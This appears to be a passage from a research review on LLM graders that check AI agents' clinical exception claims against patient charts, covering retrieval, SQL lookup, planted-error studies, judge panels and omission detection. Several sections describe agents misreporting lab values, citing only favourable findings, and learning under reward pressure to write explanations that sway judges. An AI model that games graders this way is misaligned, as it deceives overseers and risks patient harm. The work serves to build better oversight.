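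Searching only the current admission also lowered agreement, from 89.3% with the whole chart to 84.1%, using 50 facts and otherwise the same settings. The loss could be larger for exception claims, which often rest on old events. If a patient who had angioedema six years ago is now admitted with a broken hip, the orthopedic staff would have little reason to describe the swelling again.

Retrieval can cause false acceptances too, though the VeriFact figures don't count these separately. The search retrieves facts that resemble the claim, so for "the patient can't tolerate beta-blockers" it will readily find an old note about dizziness on metoprolol. A later note that the patient "is doing well on bisoprolol" (another beta-blocker) shares few words with the claim and may rank too low to reach the judge. Also searching for the opposite of each claim would help.

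Dates are another weak point. Chung and colleagues tried listing the facts by relevance, by date and by time before discharge. None was clearly best, and they concluded that the judge was insensitive to order and to time cues. In the invented lisinopril case, a potassium of 4.4 came two hours after the 5.8. A judge insensitive to time might be given both values and still treat the 5.8 as current.

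Errors can also arise before the search begins, when an LLM splits the text into atomic facts. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as a core part of checking text, and in VeriFact the LLM sometimes did it badly. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. From this, the LLM claimed that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no sense. A grader that split an agent's reason this way would penalize the agent for something it never claimed.

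Checking whole sentences avoids that error but causes others. When Chung and colleagues split the physicians' summaries at sentence boundaries, 19.8% of the pieces weren't statements that could be true or false, mainly because they were vague or incomplete, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims. A sentence can also combine a supported claim with an unsupported one, yet receive only one label. For example, the record might support only one of the two claims in "Potassium 5.8, prior angioedema on lisinopril."

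### Turning a claim into a database query

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks claims about laboratory values and drug records with an exact lookup instead of a search for similar text. It takes a claim such as "the patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours" and returns true, false or "not enough information", along with the table rows that led to the answer.

DOSSIER first tags the medical terms in the claim with codes from the Unified Medical Language System, a standard vocabulary that gives "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" the same code. An LLM then receives the tagged claim and the tables' column headings, but none of the patient's data, and writes a database query in SQL. The query runs on the hospital's own computer and can use both the patient's tables and a knowledge graph, a collection of 7.3 million general statements from medical abstracts, such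 as "warfarin is a blood thinner". That statement lets a query for blood thinners find a row that lists only warfarin.

Finally, DOSSIER counts the rows. For the claim that a patient received a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels) at least twice, the LLM specifies a range of two or more. The claim is true if there are two or more rows and false if there is only one. If there are none, DOSSIER answers "not enough information", because the patient may have received the drug without the tables recording it.

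The researchers wrote 20 templates and filled them in with terms and values to make 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions, also from MIMIC-III. They wrote a correct query by hand for each template to supply the right answers. With Claude-2, the best of the three LLMs they tried, DOSSIER was right on 84% of the claims that needed one table and no outside knowledge, and on 69% to 75% of the harder kinds. A version without the knowledge graph reached 96% on templates that matched an earlier collection of real questions from doctors and nurses.

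About half of the claims had "not enough information" as the right answer, so a system that always gave that answer would have scored around 50%. Only a tenth of the claims were false, so the test is a weak measure of the ability to catch contradictions. When Claude-2 paraphrased 500 of the claims, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%, and an agent's reasons would vary in wording much more than these paraphrases.

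Claude-2 dates from 2023, and current models write much better queries, so the kinds of error DOSSIER made are now more informative than its error rate. Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues examined 50 mistakes. In 34%, the tagging step had missed a medical term. For a claim that a patient had received a product containing penicillin, for example, the taggers returned the code for a penicillin allergy. In 22%, the query's logic was wrong. For a claim about heart rates below 142, the LLM wrote a query for rates of 142 or more. Another 10% came from near-duplicate codes. The tables listed saline under one code, the LLM chose another, and nothing in the knowledge graph connected the two. A better LLM would be unlikely to reverse an inequality, but it could still choose the wrong one of two codes for the same fluid.

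Because DOSSIER returns rows, a person can often spot such an error, for example when it offers heart rates above 142 as proof of rates below 142. The researchers checked 100 correct true-or-false answers, and the rows supported all of them. An empty result, however, gives a reader nothing to inspect. If the query looks for the wrong code, the answer is "not enough information", just as it would be if the patient had never had the drug. During training, nobody reads the rows, so the grader would need an automatic check that each row concerns the right drug or test.

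The rule for empty results needs adjusting for exception claims. Suppose the agent cites a potassium of 5.8 and the laboratory table shows only a 4.4. A query for a value of 5.8 finds no rows, so the claim is labeled "not enough information" when it should be labeled false. A safer query would fetch every potassium result from the relevant days and leave the comparison to a second step. It would also return the repeat test in the lisinopril case even if the agent hadn't mentioned it, although most omitted findings are harder to catch.

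### When notes and tables disagree

The notes and tables in a patient's chart can conflict. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 105 notes from MIMIC-III. Eight annotators picked out 8,042 items that should have a counterpart in the tables, such as drugs, measurements and diagnoses, and checked whether the tables supported what was written about each one. The tables did not support the note for 2,195 items (27%). The share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes.

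Not all of these inconsistencies are mistakes in the chart, because an item counted as inconsistent whenever the tables didn't support it, including when they had no matching entry. But the rate is high enough that a grader querying only the tables could reject a good share of the true claims an agent had taken from a discharge summary.

Many of the comparisons also require judgment. A note may describe a patient's state when the table holds only the underlying measurements, or mention a trend that the table records only as a series of values. "No rash" in a note could match "rash: none" or "skin integrity: intact" in the table. For an exception claim such as "persistently low blood pressure", the grader has to decide how low the pressure must be and for how long.

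Kwon and colleagues built an LLM system, EHR-Inspector, to do the annotators' job. It divides a note into topics, converts expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates, picks out the items and looks each one up with search tools. A separate LLM scored the results and accepted reasonable alternatives to the annotators' choices. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of four models, EHR-Inspector found and correctly classified 73% to 80% of the annotators' items, depending on the type of note. About 72% of the items it reported were right. An older system running on the same model found and correctly classified 28% to 49%. When the scoring accepted only the annotators' own choices, EHR-Inspector's figures were six to nine points lower.

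The researchers sorted 100 errors from each model by type. For every model, the most common error was a premature conclusion, meaning it stopped searching before it had enough evidence. VeriFact's errors with five facts also came from searching too little, but there a fixed limit ended the search, while here the model chose when to stop. Letting a model search freely is therefore not enough. Before any rejection, a grader could require a minimum search that covers, for example, the allergy list, all notes that name the drug and the full prescription history.

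More tools didn't always help. When Kwon and colleagues removed the tools that match terms in a note to entries in the tables, the system's combined accuracy score (F1) rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. When they removed the tools for retrieving records by time and value, it fell to 71.3. Renaming the tables and columns lowered the score from 74.4 to 69.7, so part of the system's success came from models having already learned the layout of this well-known public database. Results would probably be somewhat worse at hospitals with their own layouts.

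EHR-Inspector discards anything in a note that concerns the past or a future plan, because the tables in MIMIC-III mostly cover the current stay. Without this filter, the share of reported items that were right fell from 72% to 63%. A grader for exception claims would need to change the filter, because it would discard claims about earlier drug reactions without checking them. Such reactions are among the most common reasons for an exception.

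### Dividing an exception claim between queries and notes

Queries and notes each suit different parts of an exception claim:

| Part of the claim | Where to look first | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, dose and dates | Prescription and administration tables | A prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the drug |
| Laboratory value, unit and time | Laboratory table | A different unit, or a later repeat |
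| Recorded allergy | Allergy list, then notes | The entry names the drug but not the reaction |
| Severity of a reaction | Notes | Clinicians disagree about words such as "severe" |
| Tolerance | Notes, with the drug's dates from the tables | A stopped prescription has many possible causes |
| Refusal | Notes, or a transcript of the conversation | Nobody wrote it down |

Statements that suit a query can be reduced to a few fields. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) writes each statement as *p* = (*e*, *a*, *v*, *t*), apparently an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, and compares it with the matching proposition from the record. "Potassium was 5.8 mmol/L at 2 p.m." fits that form well, but "She couldn't live with the cough" does not, because what matters is how bad the cough was for her.

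Units need their own field. A level of 1.8 milligrams per deciliter of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is about 159 micromoles per liter, so a program that compares only the numbers would mark a true claim as contradicted. Ordinary code can easily convert units, compare dates, and check an agent's orders against fixed rules, so these tasks don't need an LLM judge.

Checking whether a patient tolerated a drug usually requires both notes and tables. The prescription table may show that a patient started lisinopril in March and stopped in May, but the cause could be intolerance, a lost insurance plan or a switch to another drug. Only a note is likely to give the reason. If the table shows that the patient kept collecting lisinopril for two years after the supposed reaction, however, the claim of intolerance needs a closer look.

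Checking claims against free text hasn't been tested as directly as DOSSIER tested checking them against tables. DOSSIER used four tables, none of them an allergy list, and left out notes, while VeriFact read only notes. A grader for exception claims would have to combine the two approaches and decide what to do when the sources conflict. If the allergy list has "cough" and an emergency note describes a swollen tongue, the grader shouldn't just go with the source it checked first. This is a good case to send to a person, because the note is more detailed and the possible harm is serious.

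Combining the verdicts on separate claims can introduce further errors. Suppose four claims are given to justify an exception, and the grader requires all four to pass. If it wrongly rejects one true claim in ten and its errors are independent, a fully justified exception passes 0.9⁴ of the time, or 66%. If it also accepts three false claims in ten, an exception with one false claim passes 0.3 × 0.9³ of the time, or 22%. This rule rejects more exceptions with false claims than averaging would, but it also rejects a third of the fully justified ones. The grader could instead require support only for the claims that the exception depends on. In the lisinopril case, those would be the angioedema and its link to the drug, so an error in the date of the first prescription would not cause the exception to be rejected.

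## What a grader must be shown: planted errors in an agent's work

VeriFact's test depended on clinicians' labels, which were least reliable for the unsupported claims that a grader most needs to catch. A researcher can avoid this problem by starting with correct work and planting errors in it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did this with the work of AI agents in a simulated hospital record system, and varied how much of that work the judges could see.

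Most of the tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks that use the anonymized records of 100 patients. In one type of task, the agent looks up a patient's magnesium level and orders a replacement dose if it is low. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted every task twice. Ghafouri kept a run as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based program, which checked, for example, that the agent had looked up the laboratory value before ordering. Ghafouri filled the gaps with 56 scripted runs, mostly in medication tasks, for a total of 193 correct runs.

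Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with one planted error. The errors were of eight types, including a dose ten times too high and an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight LLM judges assessed every run and every copy separately, so they never saw a faulty copy next to the correct original.

Two of the error types resemble bad exception claims. In one, the agent reports a value that contradicts the one it retrieved from the record, such as a potassium of 5.8 when the laboratory table showed 4.4. In the other, the agent ignores a laboratory result and either places an order that the result rules out or omits one that it calls for.

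### Why a detection rate can mislead

A judge that flags everything catches every error. Ghafouri therefore measured paired discrimination, which is how much more often a judge flags the faulty copy than its correct twin:

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number where the judge flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ is the number where it flags only the correct run. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags faulty copies and correct runs equally often scores 0, whatever its detection rate.

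The measure comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which planted errors in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. One small judge caught 99% of the errors but also flagged all 100 correct runs. A larger judge, which was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged. It can't have detected these errors, because it received the same text for the faulty run and the correct one, so the percentages only reflect how often it flagged correct replies.

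### What each kind of evidence added

Ghafouri's judges worked with four levels of information. These are their average results when the instructions told them to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, errors that left the answer unchanged | Δ, errors that changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
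| The above, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges performed at chance when they saw only the final answer. When the instructions asked for an overall assessment instead of a step-by-step check, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and still couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. They missed even the errors that changed the answer, because a wrong potassium value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't look it up. A grader that reads only an agent's written justification can't check such values either.

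The tool calls show what the agent requested and ordered, which exposes some errors, such as a deleted step. Seeing the record's responses helped the grader more with checking reported values and avoiding false alarms. The responses raised discrimination across all the errors by 0.39, to about 0.78, and cut the share of correct runs flagged from 39% to 7%. Honest agents therefore benefit from a grader that can see the record, because it can confirm true claims as well as refute false ones.

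Changing the instructions mattered much less, never moving Δ by more than 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same. A safety checklist did about as well as a general question. The judges also reacted little to 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, so they weren't simply responding to signs of tampering.

### The effect of showing the agent's reasoning

Also showing the judges the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and made misreported values harder to catch. For those errors, discrimination was about zero when the judges saw only the tool calls, 0.63 when they also saw the record's responses, and 0.45 when they saw the reasoning as well. That drop of 0.18 accounts for the whole decline in the table's last row.

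One possible explanation is that a judge takes the agent's reasoning as confirmation of the false value instead of comparing the value with the record's response. The reasoning came from an otherwise correct run, so it works through the task sensibly and may mention the false value as though the agent had read it in the record. Ghafouri did not test this explanation.

Some judges did make the comparison but disregarded the result. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found that in nine of them, the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the planted error was an invented sentence in the agent's reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the data. A judge that saw every step failed to flag 41 of 50 such sentences, including 11 that it mentioned and accepted.

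Retrieving more evidence would not fix these errors, since the judge already had what it needed. Part of the problem may be that Ghafouri's judges had to decide whether a whole run contained an error that made it unsafe, so a judge could detect a wrong value but rate it harmless. A grader could instead check only whether the record supports each claim, and a fixed rule could reject the exception if an essential claim is unsupported.

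Studies outside patient records suggest that the effect of showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer depends on the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Tu, Ni and Bi had judges assess answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning. On one set of questions, a small judge (Qwen3-8B) accepted about half of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning (8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more right ones (44%, up from 9%). When Tu and colleagues broke up the flow of the reasoning by inserting true but irrelevant facts, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, so they were responding partly to fluency.

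*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI judges 142 AI-written diagnostic analyses that physicians had scored as failures. The judges also had the correct diagnosis, yet they passed between 48% and 100% of the failures. The judges were small or older models, and the test included no good analyses for comparison, so the judge that passed everything may have been unable to tell good analyses from bad at all, rather than being swayed by fluent writing.

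Ghafouri's errors were planted in existing text, and nobody wrote the reasoning to persuade a judge, so the fall of 0.18 doesn't show how a judge would respond to an agent that argues for a false claim. In *Med-StepBench*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by attaching plausible but wrong explanations to false statements about PET/CT scans. Models that could see the scans became more likely to accept the statements. An agent trained with rewards for passing the grader could learn to write explanations with the same effect.

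A grader can't ignore the agent's reason altogether, because the reason includes the exception claim. But the grader can check "potassium was 5.8" against the record before it sees the argument built on that value. Ghafouri's judges caught 49% of misreported values on average when they saw the reasoning, and at least 63% when they didn't. If the reward for an undetected lie equaled the penalty for a detected one, an agent that lied about a value would roughly break even at 49% and lose on average at 63% or more.

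### Combining judges with fixed rules

The judges and the rule-based program caught different errors. These are the detection rates when the judges saw everything:

| Planted error | Copies | Judges, on average | Majority of judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
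| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Together, the program and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors, including every error that wasn't a misreported value. The dozen or so that both missed must therefore have been misreported values, about a fifth of that type.

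The program's results somewhat overstate its accuracy. Ghafouri used it to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them, and a hospital's own rules would have no such guarantee. Still, the program found problems that the benchmark's grader could not, because that grader checks only the final answer and the orders. The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. Among 587 unedited agent runs that the grader had accepted, the program flagged nine. In each of these, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result that would justify the decision.

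Medical training did not improve the judge. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the original, and it was the only judge to miss tenfold overdoses, passing four of nine. The study covers short tasks in a single simulated system. Its judges are weaker than the best current models, so their detection rates are probably out of date, but even a much better judge can't detect an error that doesn't show in the evidence it is given.

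### From error rates to wrong verdicts

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 exception claims and 60 are unsupported, roughly the share of physicians' exceptions that Persell's reviewers did not accept. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges in Ghafouri's study, caught 85% of errors and flagged 3% of correct runs. At those rates:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 51 | 9 | 60 |
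| Supported claims | 28 | 912 | 940 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

About 65% of the flags are right, and only 1% of the accepted claims are unsupported. But if all 60 unsupported claims are misreported values, and the grader catches them at the average rate of 49%, it finds 29 and misses 31. It is then right on 941 of the 1,000 claims. A grader that accepted every claim would be right on 940.

Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. The false-alarm rate is hard to measure precisely. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of its warnings would be wrong if 5% of runs were faulty.

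A check of real AI answers produced warnings of similar quality. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each atomic claim against passages from European guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 flagged claims and found that 284 (47%) were real errors and 235 agreed with the guideline. Most of the others were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

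That last group is a particular risk for exception claims, because an agent and a grader using different editions of a guideline can disagree about a threshold even when both have read the chart correctly.

### When judges disagree

Adding judges did little to reduce such errors in Ghafouri's study. Pooling all six judges gave a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge, because their errors largely overlapped. For misreported values, a majority vote did worse than the average judge (35% against 49%) because most of the judges missed the same cases.

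Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap on a task much like checking a claim against a chart. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

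independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. (Many of the sentence pairs were ones that people also disagree about.) *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ten judges were worth about three and a half.

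Agreement among judges is thus weaker evidence than it looks, but disagreement can still help identify unreliable verdicts. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reassess the smaller model's verdicts. The two models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505), and the smaller model's verdicts were much less reliable where they disagreed. Of the flags that GPT-5.4 confirmed, 61% were real errors, compared with 22% of those it did not confirm. GPT-5.4 also disputed 11 of 300 claims that the smaller model had accepted. A physician who didn't know the verdicts found three of those 11 wrong, but only two of 89 claims drawn from the undisputed ones.

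The twelvefold difference is only a rough guide, because the numbers are small and only one physician was involved. It still supports sending disputed claims to a person first, which here would mean reviewing fewer than 4% of accepted claims. But at these rates, about two thirds of the wrong claims would be among the undisputed ones, because there are so many more of them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes the same general point, that any method that relies on disagreement will miss errors most judges share. A hospital would also need to review a random sample of the claims on which its judges agreed.

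Chatrath and colleagues provide further evidence from patient records. Three AI systems produced the reference answers for their benchmark's 750 audit questions. Clinicians reviewed a sample and agreed with the reference answer in all 46 cases where the systems had been unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where the systems had split two to one. The clinicians read the systems' reports rather than searching the records themselves, so they could have missed the same things the systems missed. Escalation would also take more work here, because the three systems failed to agree on 194 of the 750 questions (26%).

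### When the grader has to find the evidence

Ghafouri's judges had an easier job than a real grader would, because they saw what the record returned for the agent's requests. If the agent never asked for a second potassium result, the judge did not see one. A grader that searches the chart itself could find that result, but it could also search badly.

Chatrath and colleagues tested sixteen systems, and the results give some idea of how well current models do this work. Each system had to find the evidence in the record and the relevant standard in a collection of policy documents. It could then answer yes, answer no, or abstain because the record lacked the necessary data or the data were medically ambiguous. These options suit a grader, which could request more evidence when data are missing and consult a clinician when they are ambiguous.

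The systems chose the right one of the four answers in 65% to 76% of cases. All sixteen were too reluctant to abstain. They gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of the cases where they should have abstained, and abstained in only 7% to 17% of those where the record settled the question. As a grader, such a system would often accept or reject an exception that could not be decided from the chart.

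The systems also reached some of their correct answers by unsound methods. Clinicians had listed prohibited shortcuts for each type of question, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. When an answer counted as correct only if the system had avoided these shortcuts, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 73% to 58%, although it was the system least likely to answer when it should have abstained.

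Running a system several times would not reliably expose its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 of the cases, and in 14% to 21% of them a system gave the same wrong answer all three times. They also raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high. It wrote 72% more text, but its accuracy only went from 71.6% to 72.3%, well within the margin of error.

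For the patient with cirrhosis whose abdominal fluid nobody had tested, three systems correctly answered that the data were lacking. None met any of the five requirements clinicians had set for a sound investigation, such as confirming whether anyone had tested the fluid. One of them still reported 95% confidence in its answer, and another reported 0%.

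## Selective citation: graders notice what is present and miss what is absent

In the invented lisinopril case, the agent cites the potassium of 5.8 and leaves out the repeat value of 4.4. Checking the cited claims more accurately won't expose the omission, because the score would be the same if the repeat test had never happened.

Training can make selective citation worse by favoring short, one-sided reasons. If an agent is rewarded only when every claim passes, and the grader wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, then adding "the repeat was 4.4" cuts the agent's chance of a reward by a tenth and gains it nothing.

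People who check political and news claims know this problem well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. Splitting a text into atomic claims can lose what the claims implied together, even if each one remains true. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, has a separate label for claims that are misleading because of conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that every prototype of its fact-checking software had an F1 score near zero for this label, partly because fewer than 7% of the training examples carried it.

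### Notes with a known gap

The most detailed medical test concerns AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note can find omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one copy containing a single known error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was an added or altered statement.

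Most of the work was making sure that a fact was missing. A model-run audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the clinicians' 98 notes, so those notes couldn't serve as the clean versions. Instead, the researchers had a model list the facts in each transcript, used three other model calls to criticise the list, and repaired the note to match it. On consultations that had a list written by the authors, the extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts.

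They then mapped every place where the note stated each fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once, so deleting one sentence often left the fact in the note. After each deletion, models from two families checked that the fact was gone, that no other fact had gone with it and that the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed. The researchers discarded the rest and built other pairs in which they deliberately left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact.

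They tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices: whether to ask about unsupported statements only or about missing information too, whether to request a yes/no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. Their paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half. Chance is therefore 0.5, whereas in Ghafouri's measure chance was 0.

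The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the best design had little practical use, since it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes. Two designs flagged over 40% of notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of clean notes.

All eight designs ran on one GPT-family model with its reasoning switched off. A Gemini model did better on single notes, where one design flagged about 20% of the omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean notes. The Gemini model still scored much higher on added or altered content (0.95 to 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 to 0.68). Letting the GPT model reason at length raised one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered content also rose.

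### Why the usual fixes failed

Fox and colleagues first tried rewording the instructions. One judge, which their company uses in production, had been instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting this line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26% and left the false-alarm rate at 12%, but paired discrimination reached only 0.56. Asking eight times and combining the answers added only about 0.04 on average, because a judge that misses a gap once will usually miss it again.

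They also used an optimiser called GEPA, in which a second model reads the judge's mistakes, rewrites its prompt and keeps the rewrites that score better. When the search started from the best of the eight designs, the winning rewrite improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on 47 consultations held out from the search. For another judge, the winning rewrite gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it but lost 2.3 points on the 47.

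DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found much the same when LLM judges looked for missing information in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Adding worked examples and more detailed instructions to one prompt raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 flagged from 27% to 68%. But Llama 3.3 did not get better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Its AUC, the probability of ranking an incomplete answer below a complete one, went from 0.65 to 0.64.

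Graders probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no text for them to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that language models are poor at noticing deleted text even when they have the original, and suggests that the attention mechanism can't easily attend to a gap. Models detected the gaps more easily when a marker such as "missing line" replaced the deleted text. A grader can't use this fix because it would need to know where the gap was to insert the marker.

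### Listing the facts before reading the note

The fix that worked was to ask about named facts instead of asking "is anything missing?" In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model first reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the pipeline rechecks any that seem absent. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

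The second version does all this in one prompt, which came from an earlier GEPA search. The prompt has the judge list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one, but the judge had no room to do this during the search. The prompt worked when the researchers let the judge reason at length. They ran it three times per note and flagged the note if most runs scored it below ten.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes missing a critical fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
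|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about a tenth as much per note, but it returns only a number. The pipeline names the missing fact, so a clinician can look it up and an agent can respond to it.

The list alone explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The method of combining the verdicts also matters. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so one missing fact barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, compared with 7.6% for a threshold on the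 average.

The pipeline was worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered statements (0.66), because the listed facts are still present when an invented one is added. A grader would therefore need both kinds of check.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline themselves. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had produced which judgment, and sided with the pipeline every time. The results were less clear-cut on real notes from the same team's audit of commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of notes the audit had cleared, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44% respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on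 the real notes, it caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Neither version could detect when a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about as often as it flagged clean ones. It is debatable whether these notes are deficient, since a careful reader would find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the fact was restated under a different heading, where someone checking only the relevant section would miss it.

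### Learning what matters from past summaries

Hospital records are much longer than a consultation transcript, so listing every fact takes a lot of work, and most of the facts don't matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) judged importance by what clinicians had chosen to include in past summaries. They used 5,000 hospital admissions, each with its notes and a clinician-written brief hospital course, the kind of summary that VeriFact checked. GPT-5-mini marked which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes had a counterpart in the admission's summary, and a small model was trained to predict these marks.

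For a new admission, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the notes by the predicted chance that a clinician would include them. An LLM then checks the top 100 against the AI-written summary and flags any that the summary doesn't cover as candidate omissions. The comparison system works the same way, except that GPT-5-mini rates the importance of every sentence directly.

Two clinicians reviewed each system's top ten candidates for 25 admissions, without knowing which system had produced them:

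| Candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| By both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |

The advantage is less certain than it looks from these figures. The two systems did about equally well on the single top-ranked candidate. They also ranked a separate set of 300 clinician-labelled sentences about equally well, at least under the study's main definition of importance. The review contained no decoys, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a trivial omission. It also measured only precision. To count the omissions that OmitEHR missed, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

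A standard learned from summaries may also be wrong for exception claims. A potassium that returns to normal within two hours is easy to leave out of a summary of a hospital stay, but it is decisive when an agent withholds a drug because of the first reading. A grader of exception claims would need the ranking to depend on the clinical question, as Lin and colleagues suggest.

### Applying the method to an exception claim

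These studies tested notes, summaries and chatbot answers, but not arguments for departing from a guideline, so what follows is an inference from their results.

The grader would first receive the proposed departure and the chart, but not the agent's reason. It would list the findings that favor the departure and those that weigh against it, then read the reason and check whether the agent had addressed each one. The order matters because a grader that has already read "potassium was 5.8" may look for high potassium in the chart and stop once it finds it. Ghafouri's judges were also worse at catching false values after they had read the agent's reasoning, which is another reason to make the list first.

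In the lisinopril case, the list would include these entries:

| Finding in the chart | Bearing on the decision | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium 5.8 | Favors a delay | Cited it |
| Potassium 4.4 two hours later | Weighs against a delay | Left it out |
| Allergy list: cough on lisinopril | May favor a switch to an ARNI | Cited angioedema instead |

An ordinary claim check could catch the third problem, because the agent said something the chart doesn't support, but catching the second requires the list.

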